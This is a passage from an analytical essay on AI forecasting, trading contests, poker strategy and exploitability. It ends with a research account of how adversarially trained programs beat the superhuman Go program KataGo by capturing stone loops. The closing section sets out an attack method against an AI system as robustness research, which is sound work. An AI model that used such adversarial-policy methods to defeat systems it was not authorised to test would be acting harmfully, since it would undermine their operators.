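The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will soon far surpass people at most real-world tasks. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. Their reason is "irreducible error", the p(1 − p) in the formula above. If the best human forecasts are already close to the true probabilities, no forecaster can do much better.

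No AI system has so far reliably beaten top human forecasters in either series, which fits the prediction. It fits a rising trend equally well, because a system that is going to surpass people has to match them first. Neither series tests geopolitics alone, since both include financial questions. *Astral Codex Ten* judges the bots to be slightly ahead on those and people slightly ahead on everything else.

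The argument for a ceiling on forecasting accuracy is weakened by the fact that irreducible error depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has read the newspapers may give a rail strike a 40% chance, while someone who has also read the union's notice to its members may give it 90%. A system that reads more than any human team can therefore has a lower irreducible error. How much lower is unknown, and the difference may be very small for an election in an evenly divided country.

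*Astral Codex Ten* expects a decisive answer within two years, which is plausible only if the bots pull well ahead. With 99 questions, the spring contest had a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. Cutting that to one point would take roughly 1,300 questions, so a small advantage could go unnoticed for years, although Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a small advantage isn't meaningful.

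If they are right, the result would still count against the proposed limit in this domain. Their ceiling applies to both people and machines, and AI systems that reach it are as good as the best human forecasters. The proposed limit implies that AI systems should have stopped improving well below that level.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their self-interest. Parity in forecasting is little evidence about persuasion, because a listener can grow suspicious, ask questions or walk away. Opinion surveys before and after a conversation wouldn't settle the question either, since people lose nothing by agreeing with an argument in a survey. A fair test would compare AI systems with trained human persuaders, using listeners who would lose something by giving in.

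### Training on events that have already happened

Once a question resolves, the Brier score can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, as a test suite does for code, but the reward is noisy. Suppose an event with a true probability of 70% happens, and a model in training has made forecasts of 60%, 70% and 95%. The 95% forecast is overconfident but gets the best score, so training pushes the model towards it. Over many events with this probability, the 95% forecast averages a Brier score of about 0.27 and the 70% forecast averages 0.21 (lower is better), so training does come to favour the accurate forecast, but only after many questions.

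Developers can't wait months for each batch of outcomes, so they use questions about past events that took place after the model's training data end. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the company Mantic trained an open model this way and raised its score on Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Google's much stronger Gemini 3 Pro. However, the answers can leak if a search engine returns an article from after the event or if the model learned the outcome during training, and telling the model to pretend not to know doesn't work reliably. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that putting past examples in chronological order still doesn't reproduce the task of predicting events further ahead. Only questions about events that haven't happened yet provide a clean test, and these require waiting for the outcomes.

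This substitute for waiting works best on short-range questions, and most of the results above come from such questions. Every scored question in Metaculus's spring contest resolved by May. ForecastBench also asks about events ten years away, but the first of those questions won't resolve until 2034. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, published before the parity result, noted that the longer-range questions, which call for more judgment, were still pending.

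*Astral Codex Ten* asked for forecasts of whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One AI system read 212 sources in five minutes, charged $8 and gave a probability of 7%. A second gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three reasoned from the same history and could share the same mistake, which can't be checked until 2040.

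Forecasters may never learn the answer to a conditional question. A government that wants to know how many colds a new vaccine programme would prevent can observe the outcome only if it runs the programme, and even then it won't see what would have happened without it. ForecastBench's original design included questions about pairs of events, which can be used to estimate how likely the second is if the first occurs, but the organisers didn't put those questions to the superforecasters. Besides, a planner who knows that two events tend to occur together still doesn't know whether causing one would bring about the other. An agent choosing between plans needs to forecast what each plan would cause, but it will only see the result of the one it picks.

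## Trading in markets that react

Unlike a forecast that a rail strike will begin this month, a forecast that a share price will rise next week gets worse as more people believe it. Everyone who believes it has a reason to buy now, and their buying raises today's price until the expected rise has already happened. Traders therefore face opponents as well as the noisy feedback that forecasters face.

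### Why known patterns fade

In *Markets are Anti-Inductive* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explained this with a coin of unknown bias that has landed heads nine times in a row. Induction means expecting the future to resemble the past. A standard rule for it adds one to the number of heads and two to the number of flips, so the chance of another head is (9 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 10/11. If coins behaved like share prices, he joked, the chance would return to about 50% once everyone had seen the nine heads. He also cited a real pattern in the Dow Jones index, which tended to fall on Fridays and rise on Mondays until people noticed this and published it.

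A reader of the post pointed out that a real coin stays biased however many people know about it. But traders can't predict the next change in the price of a contract that pays $1 on heads, because informed buyers will already have bid it up to about 91 cents, where it earns nothing on average. So an AI system can forecast events very well and still make no money. The systems that only matched market prices on ForecastBench had no advantage to trade on.

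According to the efficient-market hypothesis, prices already reflect all available information, so nobody can profit from what is publicly known. Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that this can't be exactly true if information costs money. If prices revealed everything, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who just looked at the price, so nobody would pay for research. But then prices would reveal nothing, and the first trader to do research would profit. The market settles in between, with just enough mispricing to repay the cost of finding it. As more traders become informed, each gains less, because prices reveal more of what they know and there are fewer uninformed people to trade with.

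Suppose a share costs $100 on average at Friday's close and $101 at Monday's. Each trader who learns this buys 1,000 shares on Friday and sells them on Monday, which raises the Friday price by 5 cents and lowers the Monday price by 5 cents. Research and fees cost each trader $200 per weekend.

| Traders using the pattern | Friday price | Monday price | Gap | Profit per trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
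| 0 | $100.00 | $101.00 | $1.00 | – |
| 1 | $100.05 | $100.95 | $0.90 | $700 |
| 4 | $100.20 | $100.80 | $0.60 | $400 |
| 8 | $100.40 | $100.60 | $0.20 | $0 |
| 9 | $100.45 | $100.55 | $0.10 | −$100 |

Traders stop joining once there are eight, because the remaining gap just covers their costs. An agent trained on prices from before anyone used the pattern would expect a gap of $1 and a profit of about $800. If it joined as the ninth trader, it would lose $100, even though every price in its training data was accurate. If AI halved the cost of research and fees, a ninth trader could join without losing money, and the gap would shrink to 10 cents. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, too, cheaper information makes prices more informative.

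### Published patterns in share prices

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured how far 97 patterns reported in academic journals as predicting stock returns had faded. For most patterns, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest (selling borrowed shares to profit if the price falls). The average return was 0.582% a month in the period originally studied, 0.402% between the end of that period and publication, and 0.264% after publication. Allowing for differences between the patterns, they estimated that returns were 26% lower in the interval before publication, and 58% lower after publication, than in the original period.

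Traders probably caused only part of this. Researchers who search enough data will find some patterns that arose by chance, and these disappear in new data whether or not anyone trades on them. McLean and Pontiff treated the 26% as the most that this statistical bias could explain, which leaves at least 32 percentage points for traders who had learned from the publication. In support of this, returns after publication were lower where the pattern was cheap to exploit, such as in stocks that are easy to trade. A later study, *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, found that the loss of performance was 5 percentage points larger for each year later that a strategy was published. It also linked the loss to signs that researchers had fitted their patterns too closely to past data.

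These patterns kept about two-fifths of their original return over an average of 13 years after publication, so Yudkowsky's summary, "Whatever is believed in, stops being real", is too strong for them. Market data become less useful with age, but they can stay useful for a long time if the pattern they show is expensive to exploit.

### AI traders in public tests

Most AI agents have lost money in public trading tests. Alpha Arena, a contest run by the research company Nof1, gave six language models $10,000 each in October 2025 to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances from $12,231 for Qwen3 Max down to $4,126 for GPT-5. Together the six turned $60,000 into about $42,300. In the next season, models traded American technology stocks, and after two weeks only Grok 4.2 had made money, according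 to 80eight's blog post *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak* (2026). Two weeks is far too short to distinguish skill from luck, and Nof1 acknowledges in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that the first season lacked statistical rigour.

In a longer test that began in January 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (*Prediction Arena*, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on the prediction market Kalshi. The models made a new decision every 15 to 45 minutes, and after 57 days their losses ranged from 16.0% to 30.8%. On Polymarket, a rival exchange, the same models lost only 1.1% on average. They traded there for half as long and could search the whole exchange, whereas on Kalshi they had to choose from a fixed list of 29 kinds of market. Models that did more research did not perform better.

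Betting on football adds the problem of how much to stake. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, had models bet their way through the 2023–24 English Premier League season at the bookmakers' actual odds. The standard formula for the share of one's money to stake is

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r,

where p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per pound staked if the bet wins. At even odds (r = 1), a bettor who believes a team has a 55% chance should stake 10%. If the belief is right, a typical bankroll grows by about 65% over 100 such bets. If the true chance is 50%, it shrinks by about 40%. A small error about one's own advantage is therefore ruinous when it is repeated.

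Every model lost money on average, and the best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% made the task much harder, since even a bettor whose probabilities were as good as the odds would have lost. The odds were historical, so no bookmaker could respond to the models' bets. Grady and colleagues blamed the losses on the models adapting poorly to a changing season and allowing too little for error.

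The largest record comes from a company that runs trading agents for its customers. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) reports that 16.2% of 3,505 customer-funded accounts made a profit over 21 days of trading memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes. Fees of 2.3% on every trade made it hard to profit, but a later fleet of agents, which mostly traded pretend money at live prices, would have lost money even without fees. That fleet closed 41% of its trades at a profit, compared with 50% for human retail traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, so it may overrepresent successful traders.

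These results support the claim that agents perform poorly in these settings. They are much weaker evidence of a plateau, since the leading models tested date from early 2026 or before, and Metaculus's forecasting bots were still well behind professionals in mid-2025. Beating a market is also a high standard, which most professional fund managers fail to meet.

### Telling skill from luck

Even a year of trading results is weak evidence of skill. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran six small and mid-sized models 91 times through simulations of the American stock market in 2020, 2022 and 2026. Runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in the 2026 simulations were only 8.7 points apart.

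Wang split each return into a part that came from exposure, such as holding shares while the whole market rose, and a remainder called alpha, which measures stock-picking skill. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. A run's alpha had a standard error of about 7.2 points over a year, so an agent with a real alpha of 5% a year would have to trade for about eight years before its alpha reached twice the standard error.

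Simulating the past is quicker, but it can overstate an agent's performance. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and sold them short after bad news. The rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when the simulation matched headlines to prices by date, because some of the news had come out after the market closed and the rule traded on it before it was published. When the simulation showed each headline only after its publication and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade. Models may also remember how prices moved in the period being simulated. When asked, without any data, whether individual stocks had risen or fallen over 20-day windows in 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 75% of the time.

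### The founders' accounts

In July 2026, the founders of two forecasting companies described very different results to Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. The founder of Preseen said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder of FutureSearch said its AI was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which is built so that a general rise or fall in prices has little effect on it. Alexander believed them, but these are the founders' own claims about products they sell.

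Luck alone is an unlikely explanation for Preseen's profit. With fair bets and no borrowing, the chance of turning $35 into $2 million is at most 35 in 2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000, whatever the strategy. But people would also repeat the story of a trader who got that lucky, so luck is harder to rule out than those odds suggest. Contests that Preseen entered beforehand are better evidence of skill. Its bot came third in the spring Metaculus Cup and, according to Alexander, beat every human in Market Pulse, Metaculus's tournament for financial questions. But forecasters in a tournament don't have to find trading partners, and a good forecast doesn't move the price.

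An AI also doesn't need better judgment than a good human trader to make large profits. Alexander notes that a person may need hours to find a mispriced contract and work out its value, and can then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. If both are equally accurate and earn 3% on stakes of $2,000, or $60 per market, a person who covers five markets a week makes $300, while an AI that covers 300 makes $18,000.

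Placing more bets also makes the feedback more useful. If a trader wins 52% of bets at even odds, that advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 2,500 bets. This takes almost ten years at five bets a week, but about two months at 300 a week, provided that the bets are independent and the advantage lasts that long. An AI that can place many small bets can thus partly overcome the noise that makes trading hard to learn from, but it can't do this with a few large decisions, such as whether to buy a company.

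Alexander asked Preseen's founder whether the AI could repeat its success over the next seven months, which would have brought in more than $100 billion. The founder said no, because there is only so much easy money on Kalshi, his AI had already taken it, and other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest. If the account is true, the profits came from mispricings that existed partly because nobody had yet found it worthwhile to look for them. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. No poll-based forecasting model would have made money against Kalshi's prices in presidential contests, where traders had staked more than $200 million. The one model that clearly beat Kalshi did so in House races that had attracted very little money, though the sample was too small to rule out that Kalshi's prices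 were unusually inaccurate that week.

### Who gains when patterns change

Human traders' experience goes out of date just as an AI's training data does, so AI isn't at a disadvantage merely because patterns fade. In the weekend example, the first trader to notice the gap shrinking can leave with a profit and look for another pattern. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of past prices keeps trading on the old one until someone retrains it.

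Language models don't have to be agents of that second kind. Developers usually fix a model's weights before release, but the model can still read the news, keep notes and fit new statistical models to recent data. The agents in KellyBench received new results after every match day and could have revised their methods, but they adapted poorly. Wang's agents reacted too late to the 2020 crash. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its lowest point and still only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

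Agents built on the same model may also reduce one another's profits. In Barton and colleagues' memecoin contest, where every account used the same Qwen model, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. If thousands of agents run on a popular model, they may all find the same profitable pattern at once, and the price will move before most of them can buy.

Outside finance, a domain resembles a market to the extent that rivals can see a pattern, gain by acting against it and have the means to do so. A supply convoy that takes the same safe road every week gives its enemy time to plan an ambush, so last month's record of safe journeys is a poor guide to the next one. The enemy's knowledge doesn't change how much fuel the trucks need for the trip. In haggling, whether a tactic keeps working depends on whether the other side can learn from it. Professional buyers remember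 a supplier's bluff and may warn their colleagues, but a family that sells a house once in twenty years has little chance to learn, so a tactic that worked on last year's sellers will probably work on this year's.

In most of these domains, patterns should also fade more slowly than in a large financial market, where thousands of people can act on a mispricing within seconds. An army that understands its enemy's tactics may still need months to retrain and re-equip. During those months, old data remain useful, and an agent has more time to notice that they are becoming outdated.

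## Poker and the measurement of exploitability

Poker players, like traders, face rivals who react to what they do, and luck makes their skill hard to judge. But the rules of poker are fixed and complete, so a program can play billions of hands against itself. In small versions of the game, a computer can also calculate exactly how much the best possible opponent would win from a given player.

### Equilibrium, best response and exploitability

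A strategy in poker is a complete plan that gives a probability to each action in every situation. A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's winnings equal the other's losses. A best response to a fixed strategy is a strategy that wins the most against it. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

In a two-player zero-sum game, even an opponent who knows a player's whole equilibrium strategy can't win more against it, on average, than an equilibrium player would.

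Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies falls short of this. Write u₁(π₁, π₂) for the first player's average winnings and u₂ for the second player's. The formula in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages what each player could gain by switching to a best response. In a zero-sum game u₁ and u₂ cancel, which leaves

e(π₁, π₂) = ½ [max u₁(π₁′, π₂) + max u₂(π₁, π₂′)],

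where each maximum runs over everything that player could do instead. The result is zero only at an equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors played for one point a round, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. Suppose Ana plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Against an equilibrium player she breaks even on average, as would any player, even one who always plays rock. Against someone who always plays paper, she loses when she plays rock (40%), wins when she plays scissors (30%) and otherwise draws, so she loses an average of 0.1 points a round. No other strategy does better against her. If both players used Ana's strategy, the formula would give ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1.

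A thousand rounds against the equilibrium player would therefore reveal nothing about Ana's weakness. Even the paper player would need about 280 rounds for the lead to reach twice its standard error. Exploiting Ana is also risky, because she can switch to scissors and win every round if she notices.

### Finding an equilibrium by regret

Most strong poker programs use some form of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which two copies of a player repeatedly adjust to each other. Kuhn poker is small enough to show how CFR works. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. The first player checks or bets one chip. If the first player checks, the second player can also check or bet. If both check, they compare cards. A player facing a bet calls or folds.

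At the start, both copies choose every action with equal probability. If the first player holds a jack, the worst card, an opening bet wins one chip when the opponent folds and loses two when the opponent calls, for an average of −0.5 chips. An opening check averages −1.25, partly because the first player sometimes calls a later bet with the jack, which cannot win. The equal mix of betting and checking averages −0.875.

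The regret for an action is its value minus the value of the current mix, so it is +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for checking. The algorithm adds up each action's regrets over all rounds so far. In the next round, it plays each action with probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero.

| Round | Chance of betting with a jack | Value of betting | Value of checking | Total regret, betting | Total regret, checking |
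|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.5 | −1.25 | +0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 100% | −2 | −1 | +0.375 | +0.625 |
| 3 | 37.5% | | | | |

In round 2 the first player always bluffs, but the second player has learned from round 1 to call with a queen or king, so every bluff loses two chips. The first player has also learned to fold a jack after checking, which loses only one chip, so bluffing drops to 37.5% in round 3.

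The algorithm makes the same update at every decision in the game. It weights each regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that decision if the player were trying to reach it, which is why the regret is called counterfactual. The weight for the opening move with a jack is always one third, so the table leaves it out.

The strategies keep fluctuating from round to round, but their average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. Total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks towards zero, and so does the exploitability of the average strategies. According to *BluffJAX* (2026), random play in Kuhn poker has an exploitability of 0.4583 chips a hand.

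In equilibrium, the first player bluffs with a jack at most a third of the time, and bets with a king three times as often as with a jack. An opponent who calls with a queen wins two chips one time in four and loses two the other three times. That averages a loss of one chip, the same as folding. If the first player bet only with kings, the opponent would fold. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that fixed patterns of play reveal hidden cards, and that mixing actions limits what an opponent can infer.

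### Programs that were strong and still exploitable

Players usually measure results in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Michael Bowling's group at the University of Alberta essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed, in 2015. Their program, Cepheus, needed over 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage. Its measured exploitability was about 0.1 big blinds per 100 hands, so low that even a perfect opponent could play full-time for a lifetime and still not be confident of being ahead.

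No-limit hold'em lets players bet any number of chips, which raises the number of decision points from about 10¹⁴ in limit hold'em to more than 10¹⁶⁰. Developers therefore had their programs solve a smaller "abstract" game, which grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. At the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the winning margin in each match among the top three programs was less than 2.4 big blinds per 100 hands.

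Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested how exploitable poker programs were. Finding a true best response took too much computation, so they used a crude approximation called "local best response". This method is given the program's strategy and uses the program's bets to calculate how likely each of the 1,326 possible hands is. It then picks the most profitable action, assuming that nobody will bet again. A true best response would win at least as much as any other strategy, so the winnings of local best response are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

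It won more than 318 big blinds per 100 hands from every competition program tested, including that year's second- and third-placed entries. A player who folds every hand loses only 75 big blinds per 100 hands. The third-placed program was the least exploitable of those tested, although it had lost to the second-placed one.

Most of the losses came from grouping hands together. Another program distinguished every hand, but its strategy covered only a few bet sizes. An opponent restricted to those sizes could win only 9 big blinds per 100 hands from it, but the local best response won 240 by betting other amounts.

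These opponents had full access to the programs' strategies, which a human rival would lack. Still, the results show that a simple method can beat a leading program by a wide margin.

### Libratus, Pluribus and the third player

A month later, in January 2017, Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played four leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. As the match began, Fortune (2017) reported that oddsmakers favoured the humans by 4 or 5 to 1. Over 120,000 hands, Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, while strong professionals usually beat their opponents by about 5.

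Libratus combined a precomputed strategy with new calculations during play, so it depended less on a simplified version of the game. Overnight, it also worked out better replies to bet sizes that the professionals had been using to probe it. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), its co-creator Noam Brown recalls the surprise at its "overbets", which were larger relative to the pot than players' usual bets, and notes that professionals now train with such programs.

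The match tested average performance, though the test was demanding, since the professionals had 20 days to look for a weakness. Bowling's group did run the local best response against its own new program, DeepStack, and the local best response lost. That result is encouraging but doesn't prove DeepStack unexploitable, because the method gives only a lower limit on exploitability, and a limit below zero doesn't show how high the true figure is.

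With three or more players, the guarantee fails. Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player wins 2 points and the others lose 1 each. If all three match, nobody scores. Choosing at random is an equilibrium in which everyone averages zero. But if Ben always shows heads and Carl always shows tails, Ana matches one of them every time and loses a point whatever she does. If she keeps choosing at random, Ben and Carl average half a point each and neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium too. Ana plays the same strategy in both equilibria, but it doesn't protect her in the second, even if Ben and Carl never agreed to work together.

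Pluribus, which Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, played six-player poker without such a guarantee. It learned by self-play and searched ahead during hands. Over 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals, it won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. This result is less conclusive than Libratus's, but it suggests that a method can work well against several people even without a theoretical guarantee.

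### Language models play one another

Libratus used 15 million core-hours of computation, all of it on poker. General language models have learned about the game mostly from text, and several contests have compared their play.

In the 2025 PokerBattle contest, nine models played for about a week. According to SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results*, OpenAI's o3 won $36,691 over 3,799 hands, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $33,641. The difference is about 150 big blinds, which one or two large pots could produce. Ohanian (2026) notes in *LLM Poker Arena*, an amateur contest, that professionals need 50,000 to 100,000 hands to measure a win rate reliably. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported that most of the models handled the game well but struggled with bluffing, position and basic arithmetic.

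Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle ran a much larger test. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the public part, a knockout between eight models in February 2026. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results, which cover ten models and 900,000 two-player hands, 20,000 for each pair. The models played every deal twice with the cards swapped, which removed much of the luck. They also saw up to 100 previous hands, including the opponent's cards, so that they could adapt.

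GPT-5.2 came first, winning 47 big blinds per 100 hands (95% confidence interval 40 to 54) and beating every opponent. It also ranked first in Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, a test of 17 models over 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables.

Winnings depend on who else is playing. In the Kaggle test, Grok 4 had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, but it came third overall because it won so much from weak opponents. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro.

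*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) instead tested each model against the same program, GTO Wizard AI, which plays close to an equilibrium. Each model played 5,000 hands, and a statistical correction for luck made these as informative as about 50,000 ordinary hands. Three models took part in both tests, with very different results.

| Model | Against other language models | Against GTO Wizard AI |
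|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +27 | −60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +18 | −22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15 | −30 |

(Big blinds per 100 hands.)

Grok 4 was the best of the three against other models and the worst against the near-equilibrium program, where it did about as badly as a player who always folds. But players in the second test had twice as many chips and no memory of earlier hands, and the error margins for Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are wide. Even so, success against other language models is a poor guide to sound play.

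Language models have improved quickly against this common opponent. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, while GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost 16, about the same as the 19 lost by Slumbot, the champion program of 2018. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) measured a loss of 13 for GPT-5.5. When the model was given the relevant expert-written rules for each decision, its loss fell to about 6, with a standard error of 2. A program that followed the rules mechanically, without a language model, lost 13. These results fit a lower but rising level of performance, and show no plateau.

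Some of the remaining losses come from basic mistakes. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, for instance by treating two cards of different suits as if they shared a suit. Li and colleagues think the larger problem is that models know many poker principles but apply the wrong one to a given hand.

### Who has measured exploitability?

None of these contests measured exploitability. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so, like the equilibrium player facing Ana, it fails to exploit some weaknesses. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. Choosing an action an equilibrium player would never choose loses chips against their program, whereas choosing reasonable actions with the wrong frequencies loses nothing until an opponent notices. They suspect that language models are highly exploitable because of the second kind. GPT-5.3, for example, answered an opening raise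 with another raise only with the very best hands, so an observant opponent would know when to fold.

Cost is one obstacle to testing this. Li and colleagues paid about $0.30 a hand to run GPT-5.5. Calculating the local best response requires knowing what a player would do with every possible hand, which can multiply the computation by more than 1,300 even with only one bet size. At that price, a test could cost $400 a hand, or $4 million for 10,000 hands. Training an opponent to find weaknesses would probably be cheaper, and researchers have used that approach against Go programs.

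*Do Language Models Mix?* (November 2026) measured exploitability directly in a much simpler game, matching pennies with unequal prizes, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. An opponent fitted to half of a model's answers and tested against the other half won 24% more than the equilibrium payoff from GPT-6 Luna and 26% more from Claude Haiku 5.5. When the models could use a randomizer, those gains fell to 4% and −1.5%, neither clearly different from zero. An opponent who knew the models' exact probabilities might still have gained up to 18.5% and 14.3%. But much of the weakness seems to have been an inability to choose at random, which a tool can easily fix.

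Mixing actions can matter just as much to a specialised program. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes an agent for Pokémon battles. On a scale from −1 to 1, a best response to this agent gained 0.117 when the agent always chose its most probable action, but only 0.0004 when it drew from its full mix of actions.

Poker adds hidden cards and several rounds of betting, and a model with a randomizer still has to work out how often to take each action. Also in November, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, compared the play of three small models with equilibrium play at every decision in Kuhn poker and four other small games. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where an equilibrium player would vary its action, the model always took the same action. Part of this came from a setting that makes a model always give its most likely answer, and results from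 models of that size are weak evidence about the leading ones.

To supply the missing frequencies, Wang and colleagues turned the output of a commercial poker solver into short written rules and gave these to language models in eight configurations. With the rules, the models' most probable action matched the solver's 76% of the time, up from 57%, and their probabilities moved about halfway towards the solver's. Language models can therefore use equilibrium knowledge once a specialised program has worked it out.

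### What the method needs

Poker is a counterexample to the general claim that training fails because opponents adapt. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) needs no record of past opponents, because it trains copies of the player against each other, and each copy faces new opposition as the other changes. In a two-player zero-sum game, the resulting strategy is safe on average even against tactics that nobody has invented yet, to the extent that it is close to an equilibrium.

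A safe strategy doesn't necessarily take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, points out that CFR programs don't exploit imperfect play as a person would. Language models could in principle do so by remembering earlier hands, but they have been unreliable at it. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tested systems over 120 rounds of poker against an opponent with a weakness they could discover. The best system, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, scored 343 with memory, 59 more than without it (standard error 29). The same model with a notepad scored 202 less than without memory.

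CFR also depends on knowing what would have happened after a different choice. In Kuhn poker, the program can calculate the result of checking instead of betting because it knows the rules, the payoffs and the strategy its copy is using. A company negotiating a supply contract can't calculate how the supplier would have responded to a lower offer. It could practise against a simulated supplier, but its strategy would be only as good as the simulation. The negotiation also isn't zero-sum, since both sides lose if the talks collapse, so even an exact equilibrium strategy would lack the guarantee it has in two-player poker.

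## How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Go has no hidden information and no luck. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying its last "liberty", an empty point next to the group. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A computer can count the score, so a program can practise against itself with a perfect verifier. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to calculate a strong program's exploitability exactly. Researchers can instead train an opponent against the program and use the opponent's win rate as a lower bound on exploitability.

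KataGo, a leading Go program that anyone can download, learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores how the game might continue. Developers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 512 visits, the 2022 version had an estimated rating more than 600 points above the best human's, which implies that the human would win at most about 3 games in 100. But the network learns mainly about positions that come up when it plays itself, and its training lacks the guarantee that counterfactual regret minimization has in two-player poker.

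### Training an attacker against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the attacker, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The attacker started with random weights and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required being able to run the network on any position, but the researchers didn't use its weights.

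The attacker trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, because it would have learned very little from losing every game to a strong one. It moved on to a stronger version whenever it was winning more than half of its games. Once it reached the latest version, the researchers raised the required win rate to three quarters and kept doubling KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits. The attacker's training took about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had played in its own training, and at most about 14% of the computation KataGo had used.

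A game of Go ends when both players pass, and an earlier attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but few once KataGo searched even a little. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it exploited a much more serious weakness.

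### Capturing a loop of stones

The new attack begins with a small group of the attacker's stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a closed loop. The attacker then slowly encloses the loop from outside, fills its remaining liberties and captures it, which is usually enough to win.

In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, the attacker started the small group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have saved its loop at any time before move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

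David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone, and can't detect when the count has gone all the way round a loop. It might then count six or nine liberties for a loop that has three, and treat the group as safe. Wang and colleagues found that breaking a loop by changing a single stone could greatly change KataGo's evaluation even when it barely affected the real position. Such loops are rare in normal play, so self-play had seldom penalised the mistake.

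More search made KataGo harder to beat, but didn't make it safe.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

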